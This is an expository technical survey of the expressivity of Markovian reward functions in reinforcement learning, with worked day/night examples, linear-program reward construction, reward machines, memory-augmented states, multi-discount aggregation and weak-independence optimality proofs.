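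A reward can express a set of acceptable policies in a strict or a loose sense. Both require every acceptable policy to have a higher value than every unacceptable one, and the strict sense also requires all acceptable policies to tie. Suppose everything except PP is acceptable in the day and night example. A reward of 1 for work gives WW a value of 2, WP 4/3, PW 2/3 and PP 0, so it expresses the set in the loose sense. No reward can express it in the strict sense, because WW and PP together have the same visit frequencies as WP and PW together, so if WW, WP and PW tie, PP must tie with them.

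A partial order omits comparisons the person can't make, and any reward that fits the remaining comparisons then determines the missing ones. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, instead let the expert label two trajectories as incomparable. They fit one reward for each objective and treat incomparability as a sign that each trajectory is better on some objective. This keeps information that a single reward would lose, but it makes the fitting harder. They prove that with two or more objectives, no model with the behaviour they require has a convex loss function, so a search that improves the fit step by step may stop at a poor solution.

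### Two tasks that no reward expresses

Abel and colleagues prove that, for each kind of task, some environment has a task of that kind that no reward depending only on the latest step can express. Abel and Ho informally claim this for every finite environment, which is too strong, because in an environment with only one state, a reward of 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the rest always works. The proof needs only one example, but Abel and colleagues give two, each inexpressible for a different reason.

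In one example, the agent never leaves its first state, day. The designer accepts only WP, but WP and WW differ only in what the agent would do at night, so they have the same visit frequencies and must have the same expected cumulative reward. The earlier recipe for making WP optimal therefore makes WW optimal too.

Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to their assumption that preferences among policies depend only on the histories the policies produce. WP and WW produce identical histories here, so the assumption requires ranking them equally. Pitis's condition on unrealizable actions also rules out the designer's preference between them. But I would not conclude that the designer is confused.

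If the designer expects the environment to change, they should state the task for an environment where night does fall.

In the other example, day and night alternate as before, and the acceptable policies are WP and PW. The designer wants the agent to take each action in exactly one state. The rows of the table show that

$$V(WP)+V(PW)=V(WW)+V(PP)$$

for every reward, because both sides count each state-action pair equally often. If WP and PW were each better than both WW and PP, the left side would be larger. So no reward expresses this task, even in the loose sense.

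Abel and colleagues add that changing the discount or the transitions doesn't help. When actions affect what happens next, the sums may no longer match, but another argument applies. If WP or PW never reaches the night, it ties with the policy that differs from it only at night, which is supposed to be worse. Suppose then that both reach it. Whenever a policy isn't optimal, changing its action in some single state improves it. A single change turns PW into WW or PP, which are both supposed to be worse, so PW must already be optimal. The same goes for WP. But then both actions are optimal in both states, so WW and PP are optimal too.

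According to Bowling and colleagues, this task violates temporal gamma-indifference. The designer prefers that the agent pause at night if it worked by day, and work at night if it paused by day. A multiplier can shrink the difference between two continuations but can't reverse it, so no multipliers fit both preferences. The published argument considers only one of the two beginnings, and a positive multiplier could fit the preference in that case. Recording the previous action removes the conflict, as the next section explains.

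However, a ranking of four policies isn't enough to determine which condition the underlying preference violates. A manager might accept WP and PW because the expected share of time spent working is exactly one half. This manager would also accept an even chance of always working or never working, although neither is acceptable alone. This preference violates independence, and a reward that depends on the previous action would still rank the even chance too low.

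### Finding a reward with a linear program

Since value is linear in the reward, each comparison between policies is a linear constraint on the unknown numbers $R(s,a)$. A linear program finds the numbers that make some linear quantity as large as possible under such constraints, and standard software solves it efficiently. For a set of acceptable policies in the strict sense, Abel and colleagues proceed as follows:

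1. List the neighbours of the acceptable policies, meaning the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.
2. Compute the visit frequencies of the acceptable policies and their neighbours.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and every neighbour's value to be lower by at least $\varepsilon$.
4. Find the rewards that make $\varepsilon$ as large as possible. If the largest $\varepsilon$ is positive, return the rewards, and otherwise report that none exist.

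The rewards must also stay within fixed limits, such as −1 and 1, because otherwise we could make $\varepsilon$ as large as we like by scaling them up.

Suppose only WP is acceptable. Its neighbours are PP and WW, which gives the constraints

$$\tfrac43\bigl(R(\text{day},W)-R(\text{day},P)\bigr)\ge\varepsilon,\qquad \tfrac23\bigl(R(\text{night},P)-R(\text{night},W)\bigr)\ge\varepsilon.$$

The night constraint is tighter. Setting the night rewards to 1 for P and −1 for W gives $\varepsilon=4/3$, and day rewards of 1 for W and −1 for P satisfy the other constraint. If WP and PW are both acceptable, their common value $v$ must satisfy $2v=V(WW)+V(PP)\le2v-2\varepsilon$. The largest possible $\varepsilon$ is then 0, and the program correctly returns that no reward exists.

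The program can leave out policies that aren't neighbours, such as PW when only WP is acceptable. From any policy, some sequence of single-action changes leads to an optimal policy without ever lowering the value from the start. Such a path can't leave the acceptable set, because its first step outside would lead to a neighbour, which is strictly worse. The optimal policy is therefore acceptable, so a path from an unacceptable policy must enter the set at some point. The last policy before it enters is a neighbour, which is at least as good as the policy where the path began but worse than every acceptable one. The policy where the path began is therefore also worse than every acceptable one.

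With ten states and four actions, there are 1,048,576 policies, but each has at most 30 neighbours. The printed bound on the number of neighbours leaves out the number of states, but the method is still efficient. For a partial order on policies, the program has one constraint for each stated comparison. For trajectories, it uses discounted step counts instead of visit frequencies. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the task, but a task that ranks a million policies in full is very long to write down.

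The method assumes that rewards can be any number. Abel and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable reward function exists is NP-hard when every reward must be 0 or 1, so no efficient general method is known for that case.

### One reward for several environments

A designer who isn't sure which environment the agent will face can put the constraints from several environments into one program. The combined program may have no solution, even when each environment has a suitable reward. Abel and colleagues show this with two environments in which the actions have opposite effects, but their rewards depend only on the state. A reward that also depends on the action would solve their example by favoring the right action in each state.

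The problem also arises for rewards on state-action pairs. Suppose the designer ranks WW first, PP last, and WP and PW tied in between. Let $x$ be the extra reward for working instead of pausing by day, and $y$ the extra reward by night. If day and night alternate, the tie requires $\tfrac43x=\tfrac23y$, so $y=2x$. In a second environment, the first night never ends, so both frequencies are 1 and the tie requires $y=x$. Each environment has a suitable reward, but only $x=y=0$ satisfies both equations, and that reward makes all four policies tie.

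### Experiments with random tasks

To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments. The standard environment had a discount of 0.95, four states and three actions, which allow 81 policies that never randomise. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies, and how much those policies differed. For each setting, they drew 200 sets and ran the linear program on each.

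In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward that expressed them. Rewards could express more sets in the loose sense than in the strict sense, and fewer sets as the number of acceptable policies grew or the differences between them increased. For pairs, differences matter because, by the argument about single changes, a reward can make two policies the only acceptable ones only if they differ in exactly one state. Just 8 of the 80 possible partners for a policy meet this condition.

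These results don't measure how often people's actual tasks are inexpressible, because people don't choose acceptable policies at random. Someone who accepts two policies often also accepts their combinations, and such sets are much easier to express. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends may depend on the environments they chose.

They then tested whether an agent could learn from a reward the program had produced. The grid world contained a goal and a fire, and 35% of the agent's moves slipped sideways. The two acceptable policies were very cautious. Under both, an agent next to the fire moved in a safe direction and relied on slips to make progress. The agent learned using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state. Each of the 50 runs had 250 episodes of ten steps.

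With the program's reward, the agent quickly learned one of the acceptable policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended slightly short of a perfect match with the acceptable policies on average. This confirms that the program's output works as a training signal, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two rewards, because success was measured by similarity to the acceptable policies, and the designer had to know those policies to produce the program's reward.

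### Combining several rewards

A designer often has several rewards and a rule that ranks policies based on their values under each reward. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate prove that a single reward that depends only on the latest step can reproduce such a ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does. The result assumes that the environment and the discount stay the same and that the single reward must rank all policies correctly, including random ones.

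The proof uses visit frequencies. If two policies have the same value under each original reward, the rule can't distinguish them, so they must tie under the single reward too. The single reward's value is therefore a linear function of the frequencies that can change only when at least one of the original values changes. By linear algebra, any function of this kind is a weighted sum of the original values, up to a constant. (The printed proof starts from an arbitrary policy, but it needs one whose frequencies can shift slightly in every possible direction, such as a policy that gives every action a positive probability.)

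Skalse and Abate compare this to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi proved that if a group is indifferent whenever all its members are, and everyone maximises expected utility, the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. His theorem assumes finitely many outcomes and covers every lottery over them. The version for rewards covers only the lotteries that policies can produce, so it requires a separate proof.

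Skalse and Abate apply the result to four rules. In the table, a reward is trivial if it gives all policies the same value. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank the policies in the same order, and opposite if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

| Rule for ranking policies | No single reward works unless |
|---|---|
| Use the first reward, and later ones only to break ties | All the nontrivial rewards are equivalent or opposite to each other |
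| Use the lowest of the values | One reward gives the lowest value for every policy |
| Count how many values reach their thresholds | Each threshold is within reach of all policies or of none |
| Maximise one value subject to a threshold on another | The two rewards are equivalent, or the threshold excludes no policy or all of them |

The condition for the lowest value is slightly too strict. Suppose the first reward is 1 for W and −1 for P, and the second is 2 for W and −2 for P. The second gives the lower value when the total is negative and the first when it is positive, so neither is always lowest. But both rewards and the lower of their two values rank the policies in the same order, so equivalent rewards are another exception.

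The lowest-value rule also gives a natural reason to accept only WP and PW. Suppose one reward gives 1 for work and another gives 1 for pausing. The lowest value is then 0 for WW and PP, and 2/3 for WP and PW. Any weighted sum of the two rewards ranks WP and PW between WW and PP, or makes all four tie.

If the designer keeps the two rewards separate, requiring a value of at least 2/3 under each accepts WP and PW and excludes the other two policies. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) generalises this by proving that, for any set of deterministic policies, some list of rewards characterises the set. Thresholds on values from the start state still can't separate policies that differ only in what they do in a state the agent never reaches.

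### Caution about the total reward

Skalse and Abate also ask whether a designer can make an agent cautious by changing its reward. Someone may prefer a guaranteed total reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble has a higher average. The usual way to express this is to maximise the expected value of a concave function of the total, such as its logarithm, which gives each extra unit less weight than the one before.

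If two rewards use the same discount of at least 0.5 and rank all endless trajectories in the same order, then one reward's total is always a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant, so the two rewards also agree about every gamble. No latest-step reward can therefore have a total that equals a standard exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic function of the original total for every trajectory, unless the original reward gives every trajectory the same total.

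The two rewards in the earlier W/P example ranked the four trajectories the same way but disagreed about a coin toss. One of those rewards depended on the previous step, and there were only four trajectories to rank. When rewards depend only on the latest step and trajectories are endless, there are so many comparisons that the ranking of trajectories alone determines the attitude to risk.

Skalse and Abate leave open whether the discount has to be at least 0.5. Some lower limit is necessary. One counterexample has a single state, three actions with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and a discount of 0.1. All later steps together add at most about 0.11, so the first step at which two trajectories differ determines which is better. Raising the middle reward to 0.6 doesn't change the order of any two trajectories. But it makes always taking the middle action better than an even chance of the best and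 worst trajectories, when the two were tied before. Designers rarely use discounts this low, so the exception matters little in practice.

The theorem covers all sequences of states and actions, including those that can't occur in the agent's environment. In one known environment, a designer may have more freedom. If the agent can reach each state by only one route, and rewards stop at the end of the route, the state determines the whole past, so a reward can reproduce any function of the total. Skalse and Abate object that writing such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment and that the reward may encourage different behaviour in other environments.

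### Goals about what the agent could do

Some instructions concern what an agent is able to do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state." The agent can follow this instruction without ever returning, as long as it keeps the option. Skalse and Abate call these tasks modal and describe them with a reward that depends on the environment's transition rules as well as on the state and action. For example, the agent might get 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which it can't get back to the start.

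In one known environment, an ordinary reward is always enough, because the designer can work out which states the agent can't return from and penalize them. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward works in every environment unless the task is "vacuous", but they define a vacuous task as one for which such a reward exists. The theorem doesn't show that any particular task lacks such a reward.

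For example, suppose an agent can stay in a hall or enter a side room and remain there, which earns a little extra. The room's door opens from the inside in one environment but locks in another. The agent never tries to leave the room under either policy, so each policy has the same visit frequencies in both environments. An ordinary reward must therefore rank the two policies the same way in both, but under the instruction, entering is better only when the door opens.

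Keeping options open can be a sensible precaution when the designer's knowledge is imperfect. Skalse and Abate consider an agent that trains in a simulation and then works in the real world. Telling it to avoid states close to danger is safer than telling it to avoid only the danger itself, because the simulation may underestimate the risk.

### Comparing ways to state a goal

In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Rohan Subramani and colleagues compare 17 methods of stating a goal, including rewards that depend only on the latest step, with a constant discount. They count one method as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The policies may choose actions at random, but the probabilities depend only on the current state. This comparison gives only a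 partial order, because two methods can each produce rankings that the other can't.

This is true of the five methods in the table. Each can express some task that none of the other four can.

| Method | How it ranks policies | Example of a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised rewards | By expected discounted reward minus a penalty based on the action probabilities in each visited state | Earn rewards while staying unpredictable |
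| A nonlinear function of the expected total | By applying the function after taking the average | Keep the expected total as close to 10 as possible |
| Reward machines | By expected discounted reward, where the reward uses a finite memory | Alternate between work and pauses |
| Linear temporal logic | By the probability that a run satisfies a logical formula about time | Reach the goal without ever touching the fire |
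| Long-run average reward | By the average reward per step | Keep a machine running well, however slow the start |

Adding memory isn't enough to express every goal in the table. Suppose an agent chooses once between a total of 0 and a total of 20, and the goal is an expected total of 10. An even chance of each meets the goal exactly, while choosing either for certain misses it by as much as possible. Preferring a mixture to both of its outcomes violates independence, so even a reward that depends on the whole history can't express this goal.

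The most expressive methods rank policies directly or assign each one an arbitrary number. They can even distinguish WP from WW where the sun never sets. But they give a learning algorithm no structure to use, and Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the methods at the top of their expressiveness ranking is practical to optimise in general. They advise designers to choose a method for the task at hand. They also note that most systems for learning rewards from people still assume a latest-step reward.

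## Adding memory when the latest step is not enough

A preference can satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions and still have no latest-step reward, because the value of a step may depend on earlier events. In that case, the designer can add the relevant part of the past to the state. In the altered W/P example, the person disliked leaving a job half done and gave WP a utility of 2.2, which no latest-step reward could fit. If the state includes the previous action, a pause after work and a pause at the start count as different steps and can have different rewards.

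| Previous action | Reward for W | Reward for P |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| W | 1 | 0.2 |
| P | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Added up without discounting, these rewards give every history of up to two steps the right utility.

The same memory solves the task in which day and night alternate and the designer accepts only WP and PW. The reward is 1 whenever an action differs from the previous one, and 0 otherwise. With a discount of 1/2, WP and PW both earn 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1, while WW and PP earn nothing. Abel and colleagues left history-based rewards to future work and noted that the state might have to change with them. According to Bowling and colleagues, a later paper, *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), gives a simple procedure for constructing states that resolves this example.

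If a preference satisfies the four conditions, adding the whole history to the state always lets a reward fit it. But the designer then needs the full table of history-based rewards again, which is unusable for long runs. If only the previous action matters, six numbers are enough for runs of any length. The designer therefore wants the smallest memory that still lets the reward fit the preference.

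### Reaching a target total

Suppose an agent plays three rounds of a game, and its owner wants the highest chance of finishing with at least 4 points. In each round, a safe move earns 1 point, and a bold move earns either 2 points or nothing, with equal probability. Both moves earn 1 point on average, so if the reward were the number of points, every policy would have the same expected total of 3.

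The owner's preference can be described by a utility of 1 for any history with at least 4 points and 0 for any other. The expected utility is the chance of reaching the target, so the four conditions hold. But points already earned can reverse the preference between two options. With no points so far, an even chance of 4 points or nothing is better than a certain 2 points, because 2 points aren't enough. With 2 points so far, the certain 2 points are better because they guarantee reaching the target. No reward that depends only on the latest step can express this reversal, whatever the multipliers.

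If the state includes the running total, the designer can give a reward of 1 for the step that takes the total from below 4 to 4 or more, and 0 for every other step. (If moves could also lose points, a step that took the total back below 4 would need a reward of −1.) The memory needs only five values: 0, 1, 2, 3, and "4 or more". Five values are enough even for twenty rounds, which have about 3.5 billion possible histories.

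The agent needs to see the total too. Its best policy is to start with a bold move. If that earns 2 points, two safe moves reach the target for certain. If it earns nothing, the agent needs two successful bold moves, which have a chance of 1/4. The overall chance is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8. An agent that knows only which round it is in can't do better than 1/2. In the task with day and night, only the reward depended on the memory, because the agent could follow WP or PW by looking at whether it was day.

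*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* applies the same idea to many other goals that depend on the total. Its memory is a number called the stock, which starts at some value $c_0$ and changes after each reward according to

$$c_{t+1}=\frac{c_t+r_{t+1}}{\gamma}.$$

Without discounting, this is just the starting value plus the running total. With a discount below 1, dividing by $\gamma$ converts past rewards into the units of the current step. If $G_t$ is the discounted sum of the rewards still to come, then

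$$c_0+G_0=\gamma^t(c_t+G_t).$$

For a target of 4, the designer can set $c_0=-4$. The agent reaches the target when $c_0+G_0$ is at least 0. Since $\gamma^t$ is positive, this is the same as $c_t+G_t$ being at least 0, so the agent doesn't need to know how many steps have passed. Some other goals rank gambles differently when all amounts are multiplied by the same number. For example, a person may accept a gamble over a few dollars but refuse the same gamble over thousands. With discounting, an agent with such a goal may need to know the time as well as the stock.

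Researchers can also change the target by changing the starting stock, without training a new agent. In experiments with the Atari game Pong, they set the stock to make a single trained agent achieve various scores within a range. The agent learned to predict the distribution of its future total, because an average doesn't show how likely the total is to reach a target.

### Reward machines

Other tasks depend on which events have happened and in what order. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of an agent that must find equipment, then mine gold or platinum, and then go to a marketplace, where it receives its reward. The agent's location doesn't show which metal it is carrying. A reward machine records this with five memory states: nothing found, equipment found, platinum found, gold found, and finished. The agent can then receive a different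 reward for each metal, and it receives nothing if it reaches the marketplace without any.

*RM-VLM* (2026), which concerns reward machines built from written task descriptions, gives a formal definition. A reward machine has a finite set $U$ of memory states, including an initial state $u_0$, and a finite set $\mathcal P$ of facts that may be true or false, such as "the agent is at the marketplace". A labelling function $\mathcal L$ lists the facts that hold in each environment state $s$. Two more functions determine the next memory state and the reward:

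$$u'=\delta_u(u,\mathcal L(s)),\qquad r=\delta_r(u,u').$$

The reward depends on the past only through $u$. So if the agent treats the pair $(s,u)$ as its state, the reward is a latest-step reward, and standard learning algorithms work unchanged. The table at the start of this section is a reward machine with three memory states and one reward for each of the six possible moves between them.

*Reward Machines* (2020) allows the machine's memory state to determine a whole latest-step reward function instead of a single number, so a machine with one memory state can express any latest-step reward. Under the definition in *RM-VLM*, a machine with one memory state would give the same reward at every step, so even a simple reward may need several memory states.

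A reward machine has finitely many memory states, so it can distinguish histories only by a finite set of regular expressions, which are patterns that finite memory can recognise. It can count up to 4, as in the points game, but it can't count without limit. For example, it can't give a reward of $1/n$ for the $n$th visit to a place for every $n$, because each visit would need its own memory state. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) extends reward machines to rewards that depend on any pattern a formal grammar can describe, including patterns that require unlimited counting.

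Stochastic reward machines are a different extension, in which the reward for a given move can vary at random, as the price of gold might. The randomness matters if a program has to infer the machine from the rewards it observes. But it doesn't make more preferences expressible, because replacing each random reward with its average leaves every expected total unchanged.

### How much memory a preference needs

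*Rewarding Behaviors*, an early paper on the subject, says that enlarging the state well usually takes "considerable cleverness", especially if the enlarged state has to be small. Its algorithm constructs the larger state automatically from a formal description of the behaviours to reward. A designer who has only a person's preferences must first find out which parts of the past matter to that person.

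The utilities suggest a test. If the rewards are to form a plain sum, two histories $g$ and $h$ can share a memory state when every continuation $k$ adds the same utility to both:

$$u(g\cdot k)-u(g)=u(h\cdot k)-u(h).$$

We can put this to the person as a question about fair coin tosses, since the equation holds exactly when

$$\tfrac12(g\cdot k)+\tfrac12h\sim\tfrac12(h\cdot k)+\tfrac12g.$$

We could test whether remembering the previous action is enough for the W/P person by asking them to compare an even mix of WWP and W with an even mix of WP and WW. If they prefer one mix, a pause after two working steps adds a different amount than a pause after one, and the memory must distinguish the two cases. If they are indifferent, we would still need to check other continuations.

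*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) proves a related result for problems with a fixed number of steps. Haskell merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, the person is indifferent between them whatever common plan follows, and they remain equivalent after any common extension by one step. Among memories whose states can all occur, this gives the smallest one that allows the person's utilities to be calculated step by step. Economists usually choose such a memory themselves, such as a person's wealth or past habits, while Haskell derives it from the preference.

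His theorem also covers preferences that combine uncertain futures in ways other than averaging. Such preferences may violate independence, so a small memory of his kind doesn't guarantee that a reward function can express them.

### Combining people with different discounts

An agent may need memory because it serves two people with different discounts. Suppose each person has a latest-step reward with a constant discount, 0.9 for the first person and 0.5 for the second, and the agent adds their discounted totals with equal weights. This sum is a utility, so the combined preference satisfies the four conditions. But putting a step in front of two lotteries scales the difference between them by 0.9 for the first person and by 0.5 for the second. No single multiplier equals both, so temporal gamma-indifference fails.

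For example, the agent may have to choose between giving 1 unit to the first person and 2 units to the second. If the choice takes effect immediately, the second option is better. If it takes effect two steps from now, the weights are 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.5² = 0.25, so the first option is worth 0.81 and the second is worth 0.5. The agent therefore plans to give 1 unit to the first person, but if it reevaluates the options with equal weights when the time comes, it will give 2 units to the second person instead.

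In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis shows how harmful such reversals can be. An agent chooses between work and play at every step. Work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5. Working forever is worth 3, playing once and then working forever is worth 3.2, and playing twice first is worth 3.18. The agent therefore plays, planning to work from the next step on. But if it reevaluates its options at every step, it faces the same choice each time and plays forever, which is worth only 1.

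Pitis proves that no combined preference can avoid this problem without depending on the past. He assumes that each person's preferences satisfy the four conditions and dynamic consistency, and requires the same of the combined preference. The combined preference must also rank two options equally whenever everyone does, give each person some influence, and exist whatever preferences the people have. These requirements can't all hold if there are three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two.

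The proof uses Harsanyi's theorem, which makes the combined value a weighted sum of the individual values with fixed weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. Suppose that after some action, two plans differ in value by $\Delta_1$ for the first person and by $\Delta_2$ for the second. Just before the action, we can calculate the combined difference in two ways. Discounting each person's difference separately and then adding gives the left side below, while adding first and then applying the combined discount $\gamma$ gives the right side:

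$$w_1\gamma_1\Delta_1+w_2\gamma_2\Delta_2=\gamma\,(w_1\Delta_1+w_2\Delta_2).$$

If only the second person is indifferent between two plans, then $\Delta_2=0$ and the equation requires $\gamma=\gamma_1$. If only the first person is indifferent, it requires $\gamma=\gamma_2$. Both requirements can hold only if the two people have the same discount.

The solution is to let the weights depend on the past. After every step, the agent multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount and divides it by the combined one:

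$$w_i\leftarrow w_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=1$, the weights after two steps are 0.81 and 0.25, so the agent gives the first person 1 unit, as planned. In the work-and-play example, the weights after playing once are 0.9 for work and 0.5 for play. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while playing once more before working is worth 2.68, so the agent works.

This memory consists of one number for each person or objective, whereas the number of histories can grow exponentially with their length. When the discounts are constant, the agent only needs to count steps, because the weights depend only on how many have passed. Pitis doesn't determine the combined discount $\gamma$ and calls the choice a normative question. The choice affects comparisons between situations that the agent reaches through different histories, but not between plans that begin at the same starting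 point, where dividing the weights by $\gamma$ at each step exactly cancels the discounting.

A more serious objection is that the judgments made at the first step control all later ones. After twenty steps, the second person's weight is less than a hundred-thousandth of the first person's, even if the second person cares as much about what happens at that moment as they did at the start. To address this, Pitis proposes "historical discounting", which moves the weights part of the way back to fresh ones at each step.

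He tries this on a version of the example in which the person gradually comes to value occasional play. With the slowest return to fresh weights that he tests, the agent plays once, works for 50 steps and then plays every ten steps. Under the preferences at the first step, this is worth 3.198, and the maximum is 3.2. The example suggests that an agent can sometimes respect later preferences while losing little value under earlier ones, but it has to give up some consistency over time.

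### A penalty on variance

Memory can't fully repair a preference that violates independence. In Bowling and colleagues' variance example, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. Suppose the designer scores each policy by its mean total minus 4 times the variance of the total.

| Policy | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the opposite of the first number | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
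| Always choose 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always choose 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Copy the first number | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

An agent that doesn't remember the first number can't score above 0.5, even if it randomises. But the penalty violates independence even with memory. For example, a guaranteed total of 0 and a 3/4 chance of 1 both score 0, while a 50/50 mix of them scores −0.5625.

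Memory can still make the best policy optimal. For any number $b$, the average squared distance of the total $X$ from $b$ is at least the variance, and it equals the variance when $b$ is the mean. Therefore

$$\text{mean}-4\times\text{variance}=\max_b\;\mathbb E\bigl[X-4(X-b)^2\bigr].$$

For a fixed $b$, the expression inside the brackets is a utility that depends only on the total, so a reward that uses the running total can express it. If we set $b$ to the mean under the best policy, that policy's expected utility equals its score. Any other policy's expected utility is at most its own score, which is no higher than the best policy's score. The best policy is therefore optimal under this reward.

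In the example, when $b=1$, totals of 0, 1 and 2 have utilities of −4, 1 and −2. After a 0, choosing 1 gives 5 more utility than choosing 0, and after a 1, choosing 0 gives 3 more than choosing 1. The agent therefore learns to choose the opposite of the previous value.

The designer usually doesn't know the right $b$ beforehand, and it may change with the environment. The designer can train an agent for each of several values and keep the policy with the best score. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* describes a similar method for maximising the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth, where the designer has to choose a suitable starting stock.

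However, no reward reproduces the whole ranking, whatever the agent remembers. Consider a policy that chooses 1 after a 0 and tosses a fair coin after a 1. Its total is 1 with probability 3/4 and 2 with probability 1/4, so its score is 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5, the same as for always choosing 1. But its histories are an even mix of those from always choosing 1 and those from choosing the opposite, so under any history-based reward, its expected cumulative reward is halfway between theirs. If choosing the opposite has a higher expected cumulative reward than always choosing 1, then this policy does too, and the reward can't reproduce the tie.

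This affects an agent that learns gradually. Suppose it starts by always choosing 1, then begins to choose 0 after a quarter of the 1s it receives. Its expected total reward with $b=1$ rises from −0.5 to −0.125, but its score falls from 0.5 to 0.4375. If training stops there, the designer has a worse policy than at the start, even though the reward has the right optimum.

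## Choosing well without a reward function

When a preference fails one of the four conditions, the designer can change the preference, accept a reward that gets some comparisons wrong, or keep the preference and look for the best policy directly. The last option doesn't require a reward function, but it works only if a best policy exists, and whether one exists depends on which condition fails.

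### Weak independence

Weak independence keeps one direction of independence. For all lotteries $A$, $B$ and $C$, and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1,

$$A\preceq B\;\Longrightarrow\;pA+(1-p)C\preceq pB+(1-p)C.$$

Mixing can't reverse a strict preference or break a tie, but it may turn a strict preference into a tie. Colaço Carr and colleagues illustrate the difference with the zero-tolerance goal mentioned earlier. If a lottery is certain to avoid every unacceptable outcome, its score is its expected utility. Otherwise, its score is $\beta e^{q}$, where $q$ is the probability of an unacceptable outcome and $\beta$ is a fixed number below all the utilities.

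Suppose a delivery truck can arrive late (utility 0), arrive on time (utility 1) or crash, which is unacceptable, and let $\beta=-1$. Any lottery with some risk of a crash then scores below −1, so it ranks below every safe lottery, and a higher risk gives a lower score. Independence fails because arriving on time ranks above arriving late, but an even mixture of either one with a crash scores $-e^{1/2}$, or about −1.65. Continuity also fails, because arriving late ranks between a crash and arriving on time, but no mixture of a crash and arriving on time matches its score of 0. Such a mixture scores 1 if it has no risk of a crash and less than −1 otherwise.

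So no reward function can express this goal, but the goal satisfies weak independence. If $A\preceq B$, then $A$ is at least as risky as $B$, and this remains true after we mix both with $C$. If both mixtures are safe, their expected utilities keep the original order.

The example works only if $\beta$ is negative or zero, which Colaço Carr and colleagues don't mention. At zero, all risky lotteries tie. Suppose instead that $\beta=1$ and the two safe outcomes have utilities of 3 and 4. A certain crash scores $e$, about 2.72, so arriving late is better. Now mix each option evenly with a crash. Arriving late drops to about 1.65, while the crash stays at 2.72. The preference reverses, so weak independence fails. The same happens for any positive $\beta$, because a higher risk then gives a higher score.

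### Finding the best policy one action at a time

Colaço Carr and colleagues call a policy optimal if, after every attainable history, no other policy leads to a better lottery over complete runs. They assume that all runs have the same finite length and that there are finitely many observations and actions. They prove that some deterministic policy is optimal if the preference is complete, transitive and weakly independent for lotteries over attainable trajectories.

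The proof first shows that replacing the parts of a mixture with parts that are at least as good never makes the mixture worse. We replace one part at a time and treat the rest of the mixture as $C$. Weak independence implies that no single replacement makes the mixture worse, and transitivity extends this to the whole series.

We write $L_\pi(h)$ for the lottery over complete runs if the agent follows $\pi$ after history $h$, and $L_\pi(h,a)$ for the lottery if it takes action $a$ after $h$ and then follows $\pi$. We construct $\pi$ from the last step backwards. At each history $h$, the later choices are already fixed, so we compare the lotteries $L_\pi(h,a)$ and let $\pi$ take an action $a^*$ whose lottery is at least as good as the others. Such an action exists because the preferences are complete and transitive.

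To show that $\pi$ is optimal, suppose we already know this for all histories that are one step longer than $h$. For any other policy $\pi'$,

$$L_{\pi'}(h)=\sum_{a}\pi'(a\mid h)\sum_{o}P(o\mid h,a)\,L_{\pi'}(h,a,o)\;\preceq\;\sum_{a}\pi'(a\mid h)\,L_\pi(h,a)\;\preceq\;L_\pi(h,a^*)=L_\pi(h),$$

where $P(o\mid h,a)$ is the probability of the next observation. The first comparison replaces what $\pi'$ does later with what $\pi$ does later, and the second replaces every action with the best one. Since no choices remain after the last step, the argument starts there and works back to the beginning. When a reward function exists, the same search gives the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a history to the highest value that any next action can achieve.

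Suppose the truck can take a road or a mountain pass. On the road, it can drive slowly and arrive late, or drive fast, which gets it there on time with probability 0.9 and causes a crash otherwise. On the pass, a rockfall causes a crash half the time. Otherwise, the truck can choose to arrive late or on time. The search starts with the final choices. After a safe crossing, arriving on time is better. On the road, driving slowly is better because it scores 0, while driving fast scores $-e^{0.1}$, or about −1.11. At the first choice, the road then scores 0 and the pass −1.65.

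The search also found what to do on the pass, although the best policy never goes there. Before the truck enters the pass, planning to arrive late and planning to arrive on time both score −1.65. Arriving on time becomes strictly better only after the danger is over. A policy that ranks highest at the start may therefore be suboptimal after some histories, which is why the definition covers every history.

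The search needs one comparison for each alternative action after each history. Twenty W/P steps require 1,048,575 comparisons, about as many as there are entries in the full table of utilities. The comparisons are also harder for a person to make, because each is between lotteries over complete runs. The theorem is therefore most useful when the comparisons can be computed from a formula, such as the truck's score.

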